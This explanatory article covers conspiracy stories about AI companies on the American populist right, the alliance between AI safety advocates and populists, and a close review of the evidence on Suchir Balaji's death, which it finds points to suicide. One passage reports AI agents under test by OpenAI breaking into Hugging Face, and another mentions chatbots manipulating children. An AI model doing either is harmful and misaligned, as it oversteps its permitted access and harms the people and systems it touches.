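# Conspiracy stories about AI companies in populist-right media and their risks for AI safety advocates

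## Who tells conspiracy stories about AI companies, and why does it concern safety advocates?

Since about 2025, broadcasters on the American right have carried stories in which artificial intelligence companies plot against the public. The best-known story is that Suchir Balaji, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was murdered after he publicly accused the company of wrongdoing. Officials ruled his death a suicide. Other stories present AI itself as a project of "globalists", a hostile term for people accused of serving a worldwide elite instead of their nation. The term has a history of antisemitic use.

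Most people who tell conspiracy stories about AI companies belong to the populist right, the part of the American right that pits ordinary citizens and the nation against elites, including those who run corporations and technology firms. AI safety advocates, the people and groups who campaign to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of human control, share some of their suspicion of AI companies. Both now ask for some of the same rules, and they shared a stage in Washington in September 2026.

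### What counts as a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory explains events as the result of a group's secret plan. People often use the term to mean that the explanation is also far-fetched, which dismisses it before anyone has looked at the evidence, but some of these theories have turned out to be true. In December 1953 the heads of most of the large American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed on a joint publicity campaign against the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Someone who alleged such an agreement in 1960 would have been offering a conspiracy theory. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

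Philosophers disagree about whether conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class. Brian Keeley, in the 1999 paper *Of Conspiracy Theories*, found no feature that identifies the bad ones in advance. He argued instead that they tend to become less believable over time. If years pass and no participant confesses and no court or newspaper exposes the plot, believers have to assume that investigators, journalists and judges are part of it too. Eventually they have to distrust nearly every institution from which people learn about public events, and the belief is no longer reasonable. Philosophers call the view that the whole class is suspect "generalism". M R. X. Dentith and other "particularists" reply that the class has no common defect. People do conspire, they argue, and each allegation has to be judged on its own evidence, like any other explanation. A generalist can answer that nobody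 has time to investigate everything, and that a poor track record is a fair reason to start out doubtful. But even a convinced generalist has to look at the evidence once a particular claim matters enough.

Calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" is a weak criticism. A stronger one is that the claim is unfounded, meaning that people assert it without supporting evidence or against the weight of the evidence. A documented concern, by contrast, is a complaint about a company that rests on records, court filings, named witnesses or the company's own admission. Unfounded claims and documented concerns appear on the same programmes, sometimes in the same hour.

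### The shows and their audiences

Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Donald Trump's first White House, has hosted the show *War Room* since 2019. It runs for four hours every weekday and two on Saturdays, and the channel Real America's Voice carries the video. AI became a regular subject on the show through Joe Allen. According to Spitfire News, Allen spent five years talking with Bannon about "transhumanism", which the outlet describes as the idea that humans are merging with machines. He then left to help start Humans First, which campaigns against unchecked AI.

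Tucker Carlson started his present podcast in 2024, a year after Fox News dismissed him. Podtrac, a firm that measures podcast audiences, ranked it tenth for February 2026, up five places in a month, according to the trade publication Talkers. Carlson's programme is the one most closely tied to the Balaji story. The title of his interview with Balaji's mother called her son the "likely murdered OpenAI whistleblower", and in September 2025 he asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the alleged murder. Fortune (2025) called the murder theory baseless.

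Radio host Glenn Beck, who founded Blaze Media, and Breitbart, the news site Bannon once ran, reach much the same audience. Neither has played as large a part in the Balaji story as Carlson has. Beck matters here mostly because safety advocates have won him as an ally.

Reliable audience figures exist for only some of these outlets. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center (2025) asked 9,482 American adults about 30 news sources. The table gives percentages of all adults and includes Fox News and Joe Rogan's podcast for comparison.

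| Source | Have heard of it | Regularly get news from it | Trust it | Distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 93 | 38 | 37 | 42 |
| The Joe Rogan Experience | 57 | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Tucker Carlson Network | 27 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Breitbart | 34 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

Five percent of American adults is about 13 million people, a large audience for one broadcaster but a small share of the country. That audience is also very partisan. *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025) reports from the same survey that 9% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents regularly got news from Carlson's network, compared with 1% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents. The audiences of Breitbart, Newsmax and Carlson's network were the most conservative and Republican of the 30 sources surveyed. Among Republicans, 14% trusted Carlson's network and 6% distrusted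 it, while 21% trusted CNN and 58% distrusted it.

These numbers probably understate the reach of a story that starts on such a show, since they include only people who name the outlet as a regular source of news, not those who see a clip on social media. Pew also left *War Room* and Beck's programmes off its list. Bannon's influence comes less from the size of his audience than from the activists and officials close to Trump who are in it.

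Infowars, the site on which Alex Jones built his career, has no real part in the conspiracy stories about AI companies. Jones falsely claimed that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was staged, and a defamation case left him owing the victims' families roughly $1.5 billion, according to *Inside the Onion's quest to turn Infowars into a comedic revenge story* (Nover, 2026). By August 2026, the satirical publisher The Onion was running the site as a home for alternative comedy, according to *The Onion's New InfoWars Is a Hotbed of Edgy Comedy* (Cobb, 2026).

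### Two camps, two opposite stories

The hosts above speak for one side of a dispute within the right. The other side, the industry-friendly right, is close to technology investors and wants fast AI development with light regulation. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) summarises a January 2026 interview on *War Room* in which the reporter Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell described four coalitions competing for Trump's attention. One, which she associated with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wanted AI to advance as quickly as possible. The other three opposed it for different reasons: populists feared for jobs, national security conservatives feared Chinese influence, and pro-family groups pointed to suicides, fake pornography and chatbots that manipulate children. Bannon called the dispute the most vicious fight he had seen in Washington.

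In the populist stories, AI companies are schemers who harm workers and children. In the industry-friendly version, the companies are winning a race against China and their critics are the schemers. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of the technology, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. "Doomer" is a mostly dismissive name for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. Political committees with money from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump use the same word. They accuse the safety movement of impeding American progress and of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, an AI company that some of the movement's main donors backed early on. The second accusation is one of regulatory capture, in which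 companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. To the extent that it alleges a concealed plan, it is a conspiracy theory in the same sense as the populist stories and needs evidence just as much.

The two camps met in Dallas on September 9, 2026, when Allen debated the investor Joe Lonsdale before a crowd that *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) called hard-right. Allen described data centers as incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies". The metaphor appeals to hostility toward immigrants, but the claim has a factual basis. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the evaluator METR published an investigation of the episode in August. Allen combined a documented concern with nativist rhetoric in one sentence, without giving listeners a way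 to tell them apart.

### How advocates and populists became allies

Many AI safety advocates, by contrast, worked in or near the AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade to persuade elite institutions to take the risk of human extinction seriously. The money produced a supply of trained people for AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but it had much less effect on public opinion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its possible worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. The Inquirer also reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Advocates' credibility was therefore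 already in dispute when they sought a wider audience.

Safety advocates found allies on the populist right who were angry at AI companies for their own reasons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, got Bannon and Beck to sign its October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In March 2026 the institute released the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which it presents as a choice between replacing people "in ever more roles" and building AI that serves them. People can agree with that wording without ever having thought about human extinction. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". The Inquirer added that these new allies do not necessarily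 share the movement's most extreme fears.

Safety advocates also had a tactical reason to work with conservatives. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress in the spring of 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) observed that conservative groups are the best way to get a message heard in a city under Republican control. The advocates supply populists with technical detail and alarming research findings about companies the populists already disliked.

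Sanders and Bannon disagreed about policy at the "Pro-Human Assembly", which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on September 15, 2026. Sanders, who spoke first, asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party by denying the party chips and access to American technology (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders looked to Congress to act, while Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred executive action by Trump (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). But they shared an opponent. Bannon told the audience that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", and Sanders attacked AI executives for pouring money into elections.

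### The letter of May 2026

The clearest product of the alliance so far is a letter that Humans First sent to Trump in May 2026. More than 60 of his allies signed it, including Bannon and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who by then chaired Humans First. Around three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. At least two signers came from organisations that campaign on AI risk. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI.

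The signers wanted mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous "frontier" models, the most capable ones, before companies release them. They argued that governments should treat systems able to help design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets as seriously as they treat nuclear power and aviation. Axios' *Scoop* on the letter contrasted this with the prevailing White House view that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and striking down most state AI laws. Even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval of models.

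Trump did not adopt the signers' view that week. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had persuaded him to back off an executive order on AI. It also reported a new poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government safety testing before release, and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the Future of Life Institute released the poll and one of its people had signed the letter, but question wording alone probably doesn't explain majorities that large.

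The signers based their case on what the models can do, without relying on a conspiracy theory, and a cautious engineer could support their proposal. They also warned against letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public "without safeguards or accountability". Read literally, that is a fair complaint about companies that release powerful systems without outside approval. But regular listeners to *War Room* or Carlson have heard other stories in which elites act in secret and mean harm, and they may well take this warning as part of the same story.

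This puts safety advocates in an awkward position. Bannon and Beck can reach voters, and perhaps a president, whom a research institute in Berkeley cannot. But advocates who accept their help can't control what else their audiences hear, and the industry-friendly right has every reason to lump the call for testing together with the murder claim. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers already see AI safety as something either to embrace or to push back against. Yet some of what these programmes say about the companies is true, and advocates who keep quiet would leave the subject to people with weaker evidence.

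How much truth is there in the allegations about AI companies in these stories? And how do the stories harm people who share the storytellers' cause but not their beliefs?

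## What does the evidence show about Suchir Balaji's death?

The best-known of these stories is about the death of 26-year-old Suchir Balaji. San Francisco police found him dead in his apartment on November 26, 2024, a month after he accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law. His parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy, reject the medical examiner's finding of suicide and believe somebody killed him for what he knew. The public evidence supports suicide far better than murder, but it has gaps, and a more thorough investigation might have closed some of them.

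### Balaji and his argument against OpenAI

Balaji grew up in Cupertino, California, and was programming on his own by age 11. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, recruited him out of the University of California, Berkeley. In almost four years at the company, he helped gather GPT-4's training data. He later said he had thought of this work as research, not as the basis of a commercial product. *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment* (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025) describes his slow disillusionment. Balaji joked to friends that AGI (artificial general intelligence) stood for "adjusted gross income", and one friend remembered him complaining that OpenAI cared too much about selling software and too little about research. His friends did not remember him bringing up copyright. He left OpenAI in August 2024, and even his parents did not know that he planned to speak out.

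He did so on October 23, in an interview with The New York Times, and published an essay on his own website the same day. American law permits some copying of copyrighted work without permission as "fair use". Courts decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. In the essay, *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?*, Balaji (2024) went through these factors for ChatGPT and concluded that none seemed to favour OpenAI.

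On market harm, he cited a study which found that traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release. He also pointed out that OpenAI pays some publishers for their data, so those it copies from without a licence lose income. On the purpose of the copying, he argued that ChatGPT competes with its sources. A book review that quotes a novel may hurt the novel's sales, but people don't read the review as a substitute for it. Someone who gets a programming answer from ChatGPT, however, no longer needs the web page that answers the same question. He thought the nature of the copied works mattered least, since copyright protects most online text to some degree.

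The amount copied took him into mathematics. Developers copy whole works to train a model, yet the model's answers rarely repeat them word for word. Balaji replied that copyright protects an author's creative choices as well as the exact words, and he proposed a way to estimate how much of that information survives. Call the training data X and the model's outputs Y. The entropy of a text, written H, measures in bits how unpredictable it is. The share of the information in X that reappears in Y is then

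(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(X)

Here H(Y|X) is the unpredictability of one trained model's outputs, which is easy to estimate. H(Y) is their unpredictability across all the datasets the developers might have used, which nobody can calculate. Balaji assumed that H(Y) is at least as large as H(X), so the formula gives a minimum of 1 − H(Y|X)/H(X). He therefore traced more of the answers' content to the training data when the answers were more predictable. For example, if English carries 0.95 bits per character and an answer carries only 0.19, the minimum is 80%. He got figures between 73% and 94% for a few sample answers from ChatGPT.

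He called the analysis rough and warned that the figures could be too high, because OpenAI's later training on human feedback may make his assumption false. The formula also has a legal problem because it counts facts, which copyright doesn't protect, along with an author's creative choices. An answer can be predictable simply because the facts allow only one. Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer, told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the essay read like the work of "a really smart non-lawyer", and a second lawyer said that it fundamentally misunderstood the law.

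The essay bears on whether anyone had a motive to kill Balaji. On November 18 the Times, which was suing OpenAI over its use of the paper's articles, named him in a court filing as one of several people who might hold relevant documents. NewsNation's *Family of dead AI whistleblower Suchir Balaji speaks out* describes him as a key witness, but Hulbert thought the Times would have used his testimony mostly "for color". Balaji had disclosed no secret information about OpenAI, which is why some people question calling him a "whistleblower", and his argument was already online. He may have known more than he published, though, and a witness who had helped assemble the data could have been useful to the Times. A motive is therefore conceivable, but weaker than proponents of the murder story usually assume.

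### What officials found

Balaji spent his birthday, November 21, on a backpacking trip with friends on Catalina Island, off Los Angeles. He came home on November 22, had a short call with his father and exchanged texts with his mother. After several days of silence, she went to his door on November 25 and got no answer. On November 26 she went to the police, and officers entered the apartment with paramedics and the building manager.

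San Francisco published its findings on February 14, 2025, in the Office of the Chief Medical Examiner's *Cause and Manner of Death Report* and a four-page letter signed by the police chief, Bill Scott, and the director of the examiner's office, David Serrano Sewell. The letter responded to a lawsuit that Balaji's parents had filed two weeks earlier to get the police records, according to *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025).

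According to the examiner's report, Balaji died of a single gunshot wound. The front door, the only way into his fourth-floor apartment, was deadbolted, and the windows opened only about four inches. Investigators saw no sign of forced entry or disturbance. The pistol at the scene was Balaji's, bought and registered on January 4, 2024. Police told the examiner's office that the bullet matched the pistol, that Balaji's DNA was on it and that gunshot residue was on both his hands. In the joint letter, Scott added that security footage and key-fob records showed nobody else entering during the period when he died. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Whistleblower’s Death Ruled a Suicide by Autopsy Report* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the facts "support that Mr Balaji was alone at the time of the incident".

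Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. The ballistics match shows which gun fired the shot but not who held it. Balaji owned the pistol, so his DNA would be on it whoever fired it. Residue on both hands would be expected if he fired the gun, but it can also settle on someone who is close to a gun when another person fires it. The best evidence that he was alone is the locked apartment, the footage and the fob records.

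The weakest piece of evidence, though news reports often repeated it, is that investigators noted recent searches about brain anatomy on his computer. The two search terms in the report are names for ordinary brain tissue, and his mother has said he was planning a nonprofit to combine machine learning with neuroscience. Someone with that plan might well look up those terms.

The medical examiner performed only a partial autopsy, which involved scanning the head and body, inspecting the body externally, and making only the incisions needed to recover the bullet and take blood and urine samples. The office deferred the rest of the internal examination. The partial autopsy was enough to establish the cause of death. It was less adequate for determining the manner of death, the official category that separates suicide from homicide, because a complete autopsy might have found or ruled out deeper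 bruises from a struggle.

The documents also contain small errors. The examiner's report gives two different apartment numbers for Balaji's home. India Currents quotes the city as dating the pistol's purchase to January 2023, a year earlier than the examiner did. Neither error affects the findings, but they gave doubters something to cite in a widely watched case.

### The second autopsy

In mid-December 2024, Balaji's parents had a forensic pathologist, Joseph Cohen, perform a private autopsy. According to their lawsuit against the police, Cohen described the bullet's path as "atypical and uncommon" in suicides and found a bruise on the back of the head. WeMoral, a company that sells whistleblowing software, reports in *Suchir Balaji and the cost of being an OpenAI whistleblower* that Cohen argued the bruise was consistent with a blow struck before the shot.

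Cohen and the city's examiner broadly agree that the bullet travelled downward, and the examiner also reports that it went from front to back. They differ over what this path implies. Uncommon suicides do happen, and Cohen's words, as quoted in the lawsuit, don't rule one out. *The Death of an AI Whistleblower* (Silverman, 2026) reports the parents' stronger claim that the angle is inconsistent with suicide. Their lawyer at the time was more careful, and by WeMoral's account said that the second autopsy raised questions without calling it proof of murder. An unusual path is a reason to examine the other evidence more closely, but it can't outweigh that evidence by itself.

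A finding that the gun was well away from Balaji when it was fired would have been strong evidence of homicide, but the examiner's report contains no estimate of the distance. It records no visible powder marks on the skin and notes that changes after death may have hidden soot.

The bruise Cohen says he found is harder to dismiss. Officials reported no injuries apart from the gunshot wound, but their partial examination can't rule out a bruise beneath the skin because it left out some of the internal work most likely to reveal one. A fall could explain such a mark. So could changes after death that resemble bruising, and Cohen saw the body more than two weeks after the first examination. He did not respond when Garfinkle and Schwartz asked him about his findings. Until other pathologists can review his photographs and notes, the bruise remains disputed.

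### Blood and hair

The parents' second expert was Dinesh Rao, formerly a senior government forensic pathologist in Jamaica. He worked in India from photographs that Ramarao sent him and had not visited the apartment. In his 28-page initial report, he questioned whether the pattern of blood was consistent with suicide and mentioned hair that did not seem to be Balaji's. Ramarao made stronger claims in public. Roca News' *Exclusive Interview on the OpenAI Whistleblower* quotes her as saying there was blood "all over the apartment" and that a piece of a wig, which was not her son's, lay on the floor.

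In January 2026 The San Francisco Standard, a local news organisation, published an investigation comparing claims like these with police body-camera footage, building records and the family's private expert reports. Hoodline's *New Evidence Rattles OpenAI Whistleblower Death Story In San Francisco* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the investigation, reports that the blood was largely confined to the bathroom and that the records did not support many of the family's main claims. WeMoral's summary adds that the footage showed no sign of a struggle.

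Body-camera footage is better evidence on this point than the photographs Rao worked from. Officers filmed the apartment during their response, while Ramarao waited outside. The family could take pictures only after officials had finished and removed the body, and that work may have left traces in other rooms. The Standard's findings undercut the claim that a fight moved through the apartment, but they don't refute Rao's reading of the pattern inside the bathroom, which is a matter for specialists.

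The hair is still unexplained. After the city released its report, the family was having a sample tested, according to Futurism. Silverman's long account, published in April 2026, still lists hair among the parents' claims and mentions no test result. The examiner's report contains nothing about hair from another person, or about fingerprints, which Rao had asked about. Hair can come from a visitor, a previous tenant or somebody's clothes, so a sample from an unknown person would not by itself show that a killer was in the apartment. A match to someone with no innocent reason to be there would be stronger evidence.

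### Doors, windows and cameras

Ramamurthy has pointed online to a disabled surveillance camera and suggested that an assassin could have entered through a window. The window was several floors up and opened only about four inches, so no one could realistically have entered through it without removing the device that restricts the opening. Investigators reported no sign of forced entry.

The claim about the cameras has more support. The parents say the property manager first showed them footage from the garage, then told them the cameras were not working, and later lost his job. They also say the building's owner gave them two days of footage, though they had asked for seven. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on whether they are true. If they are, they could indicate a cover-up, or a landlord who maintained the equipment badly and feared being sued.

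The building's records have limits as evidence that no intruder entered the apartment. A camera that was off would not have recorded someone walking past, and a fob log would miss a person who followed a resident through a door. News reports often describe the apartment as bolted from the inside, but the examiner wrote only that the deadbolt was engaged. If a key could turn the bolt from the hallway, as on many apartment doors, someone with a copy could have locked it while leaving. The examiner's report gives November 26 as the date of death because paramedics pronounced Balaji dead that day. He had evidently died earlier, and the report does not estimate when, so a search for an intruder has to cover the whole time between his last recorded return home and the arrival of the police.

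However, an intruder would have had to enter the building without leaving a trace in the fob log or on the working cameras, get into the apartment without force, take or find Balaji's pistol, and lock the door on leaving with a key other than Balaji's, which stayed inside. The Standard checked the fob data and the video independently of the police and, according to Hoodline, found no indication that anyone else had entered the apartment in the critical period.

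### The missing note and his state of mind

Balaji left no note, which his parents consider one of the strongest signs that he did not take his own life. But Fortune pointed out that most people who die by suicide don't leave one. His parents also say he was cheerful, and two friends from the Catalina trip told Garfinkle and Schwartz that he had seemed normal. The group was planning a trip to Alaska, and he was working on a new project. Security footage shows him coming home with a takeaway dinner some hours before he died.

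All of that is evidence about his mood, and it makes the death harder for his family and friends to understand. But it is weak evidence against suicide, because people can hide distress and go on making plans. One of the friends said, "maybe he was [depressed], maybe he wasn't."

But the examiner's report records that Ramarao told an investigator that her son had recently been under significant stress. She said he had left his job and was looking for another, and that, to her knowledge, he had never expressed suicidal thoughts. WeMoral reports that the Standard found that Balaji had a history of depression, which the family had not made public, and that he was taking antidepressants when he died.

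The claim that Balaji was taking antidepressants fits poorly with the official record. The city's laboratory tested his blood for a long list of common antidepressants and reported none, and investigators found no medicines in the apartment. The laboratory warned that the condition of the sample may have reduced its ability to detect some drugs, and he could have been taking one that wasn't on the list, or have recently stopped. The reported history of depression may still be accurate. But people who cite the antidepressants as settled fact are treating an unconfirmed claim as true, which is what they criticise the other side for doing, and the case for suicide doesn't depend on that claim.

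The pistol is weak evidence of his intentions either way. He bought it more than ten months before his death, while he still worked at OpenAI and long before he spoke to the Times. A friend, who saw nothing odd in the purchase, said two others in their group also owned guns for recreation and self-defence.

### The toxicology results

The laboratory found alcohol in Balaji's blood at more than twice the legal limit for driving, along with amphetamine and GHB, a sedative that some people take recreationally and criminals have used to incapacitate victims. Ramarao argued on social media in March 2025 that the combination would have left her son unable to control his muscles and perhaps unconscious. NDTV reported that she accused the examiner's office of a cover-up because it had told the family's lawyer that the GHB formed naturally after death.

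GHB forms in the body after death, so the laboratory uses a higher cut-off in death investigations to separate that background from a dose. It reports GHB in blood above 50,000 nanograms per millilitre in those cases, compared with 5,000 in living people. Balaji's two approximate results were 54,000 and 67,000. Ramarao put the natural level below 5,000, apparently in the same unit, and took a result above the higher cut-off as a sign that someone had drugged him. Her figure matches the laboratory's limit for living people, which doesn't show how much GHB a body can produce in the days after death.

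She has a point, though, that the laboratory's own rule treats anything above 50,000 as worth reporting, and the results were slightly above that. The urine test favours the examiner's explanation, because a person who swallows GHB usually has a good deal of it in the urine within an hour or so, and the laboratory reported none in Balaji's. The test doesn't prove that explanation, because the sample was small and in poor condition, and someone who died soon after taking the drug might not yet have had much of it in the urine.

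The drug therefore more likely formed naturally, though a dose remains possible. Even a confirmed dose would not show whether Balaji took the drug himself. The alcohol figure is also uncertain, because alcohol can form after death too. Neither number reliably indicates how alert he was.

### How the police treated the family

The parents' complaints about procedure deserve more weight than most of their forensic claims. According to their lawsuit, a representative of the examiner's office told Ramarao, 40 minutes after officials found her son, that he had died by suicide. She says nobody asked her about him, even after she explained that he had been a whistleblower against OpenAI. A close friend who had been on the Catalina trip told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the police never called the group for information. The family's lawyers requested the police incident report but did not get it,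 and the parents went to court before the city published its findings.

Officials dispute parts of this account, or at least their records do not match it. The examiner's report summarizes what Ramarao said about her son's stress, so somebody spoke with her about him. The lawsuit alleges that an official told her she would not be allowed to see his body, but the report states that she identified him by sight at the scene. The public documents don't resolve this conflict. The two sides also disagree about whether detectives closed and briefly reopened the case in the winter. The police maintain that it stayed open throughout.

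Reaching a conclusion within the first hour created a risk that investigators would afterwards look only for evidence that confirmed it. But several of the important tests came later. The ballistics comparison, the toxicology and the review of the building's video could each have contradicted the first ruling, and officials say none did. The haste and the long silence that followed still did harm, because the family had almost no official information for more than two months, and theories about his death spread widely in that time.

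### The lawsuits and the campaign to change the ruling

The parents have gone to court at least twice. Silverman reports that they later dropped their records suit against the police, and that about half a dozen lawyers and several outside investigators have worked for them. Police regard the case as closed. India Currents quotes the city's position that it will reopen the criminal investigation only if there is a basis for charging a crime and the legal deadline for doing so has not passed.

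The parents make their allegations about the cameras in the second suit, *Balaji v. Alta Laguna*. They filed it on September 22, 2025, against the apartment building's owner, Alta Laguna LLC, and its manager, Holland Partner Group. They seek at least $1 million on nine counts. WeMoral does not list OpenAI as a defendant. In April 2026 Judge Christine Van Aken upheld the owner's demurrer, an objection that a complaint would not support a legal claim even if everything in it were true. She found defects in six of the nine counts and allowed the parents to rewrite them.

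In ruling on the demurrer, Van Aken had to assume the alleged facts were true and ask only whether the law offers a remedy for them. People on both sides could easily misread the ruling, but she did not decide that the parents' account was false or find support for murder by letting the case continue. If the suit survives, its main value for the public may be discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The building's maintenance records and any remaining footage could then settle whether the cameras worked.

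Wang (2026) reported in *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling* that by May 2026 the parents were challenging the ruling full-time. They would not have to prove homicide to succeed, because medical examiners can also classify a death as undetermined when the evidence doesn't clearly favour one explanation over another. The best arguments for that change are the partial autopsy, the bruise Cohen reported and the unexplained hair. The locked door, the fob data and the video are stronger arguments against it. A reclassification would mean that the examiner was no longer sure how Balaji died, not that someone had killed him.

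### Where the evidence points

Balaji most probably died by suicide. The disputed details don't carry equal weight, although Silverman's description of the overall picture as "mixed" is fair if one simply counts them. The main evidence that he was alone comes from several separate records, and a news organisation has checked some of them against the family's claims. The evidence for another person consists of observations such as a bruise, a stray hair and a faulty camera. Each has an ordinary explanation, and no single account of a killing connects them.

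The claim that Balaji was murdered is unfounded because it goes against the weight of this evidence. It could still turn out to be true. Footage of another person at his door would change the assessment, as would an independent pathologist's confirmation that he had been struck before the shot. The claim that OpenAI or its chief executive arranged a killing has even less support, because it requires both a murder and a link to the company. The family's experts, whose reports concern the scene and the body, offer no such link. Ramarao told reporters soon after her son's death that she was not "pointing fingers" at OpenAI.

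There is also little evidence for the gentler story that the pressure of whistleblowing drove Balaji to his death. Daren Firestone, a lawyer who works with whistleblowers, told Garfinkle and Schwartz that isolation and self-doubt are common among them. But Mary Inman, another whistleblower lawyer, told Roca News that Balaji's case did not look typical to her and that she did not know what pressures he had been under. He had resigned before he spoke out, and his friends remember him joking about the decision. Nobody has shown publicly that OpenAI threatened or punished him. The records establish with fair confidence that he was alone, but they contain very little about why he died.

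## How did the murder claim reach a national audience?

The claim that Balaji was murdered began with his parents, who spent weeks trying to get officials and large news outlets to take it up. Then, over about two days in January 2025, it spread from Tucker Carlson's podcast to Elon Musk's followers on X and to a member of Congress.

### The parents' appeal

On December 29, 2024, Poornima Ramarao wrote on X that the family had hired a private investigator. She said someone had ransacked her son's apartment and that blood spots in the bathroom suggested a blow. She called for an FBI investigation and linked to a fundraiser for further inquiries, which had raised more than $47,000 by the time Gizmodo published *Mother of Deceased OpenAI Whistleblower Alleges Potential Murder Plot*. Gizmodo saw no strong reason to believe anyone had killed Balaji but did not rule it out.

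Musk, who owns X, replied to her the same day, two weeks before Carlson's interview: "This doesn't seem like a suicide." He had co-founded OpenAI and was by then suing it.

By mid-January Ramarao had spoken to an FBI agent and written to California's attorney general, San Francisco's district attorney and the federal Justice Department, but nobody had yet agreed to meet her. She also said that The New York Times had ignored her and that the big television networks had not called. Business Insider did interview her in December, but Carlson gave her an hour and agreed with her from the start.

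### Carlson's interview with Ramarao

News reports give dates for the interview ranging from January 14 to January 16, 2025. January 14 fits best because people were already sharing clips on the 15th. An unofficial transcript, The Singju Post's *Read the full transcript of Suchir Balaji’s mother Poornima Ramarao* (2025), shows why viewers found Ramarao convincing. She described waiting outside her son's building for more than two hours while officers suggested that she go home, and realizing that he was dead when a white van arrived instead of an ambulance.

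She also conceded points that someone inventing a story might have avoided. She did not blame the officers for waiting for colleagues before going in. When Carlson asked if there was evidence of anyone entering or leaving the apartment, she said no, but added that two of the building's three entrances had no cameras. When he asked if she believed Sam Altman was involved, she answered, "We don't know. We need to investigate it."

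Ramarao was probably an honest witness to what she had seen. She could speak with authority about her son's plans and how officials treated her, but for how he died she relied on the private autopsy and Dinesh Rao's reading of her photographs. Carlson told viewers that no honest person could look at Rao's report and conclude that Balaji had killed himself. He also mistakenly credited Rao with the autopsy, and Ramarao had to correct him.

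Ramarao told Carlson that the family's first lawyer had concluded Balaji's death was a suicide. She said their second lawyer had brought in a crime scene investigator, whose explanation for the blood marks did not match what she believed had happened. She inferred that the investigator "was bought", but offered no evidence of a bribe. An expert working for the family had apparently accounted for the blood without a murder. An interviewer who wanted to know how Balaji died would have asked what the explanation was, but Carlson asked about the mayor of San Francisco instead.

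Ramarao's reasoning fits the pattern that Brian Keeley described, in which believers respond to each unwelcome finding by adding another person to the plot. By the end of the hour she suspected the medical examiner's office, both lawyers and much of the press, and spoke of a "mafia". Her suspicion is easy to understand in a bereaved parent, but Carlson encouraged it. He asked whether she had known that California "was this corrupt", and he called Altman a friend of the new mayor after she mentioned that Altman had served on a transition committee. Altman did help with the mayor's transition, but the examiner's office had told Ramarao in November, before the new mayor took office, that the death was a suicide.

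The title and description of Carlson's episode went further than his guest had. The Tucker Carlson Show titled it *Mother of Likely Murdered OpenAI Whistleblower Reveals All*, and the description dropped the "likely", stating that crime scene photos "clearly show a murder".

### Two days in January

People dropped the claim's remaining qualifications as they passed it on. The table tracks the claim over roughly a day, with follower counts from Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI whistleblower’s death fuels ‘conspiracy theory’ boosted by Elon Musk, Tucker Carlson*.

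| Who posted | Wording | Followers on X |
|---|---|---|
| Carlson, in the podcast's caption | "likely murdered" | not given |
| A computer scientist from Turkey | "Looks like OpenAI whistle blower was murdered by OpenAI" | 35,000 |
| Another X user, with a clip of the podcast | "OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji was murdered" | 1 million |
| Musk, reposting that user | the same words and clip | 213 million |

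Within hours of the interview, someone had accused OpenAI of murder, which Ramarao had declined to do when Carlson asked her about Altman. Musk also shared the interview itself with the comment "Extremely concerning", according to The American Bazaar, an Indian-American news site.

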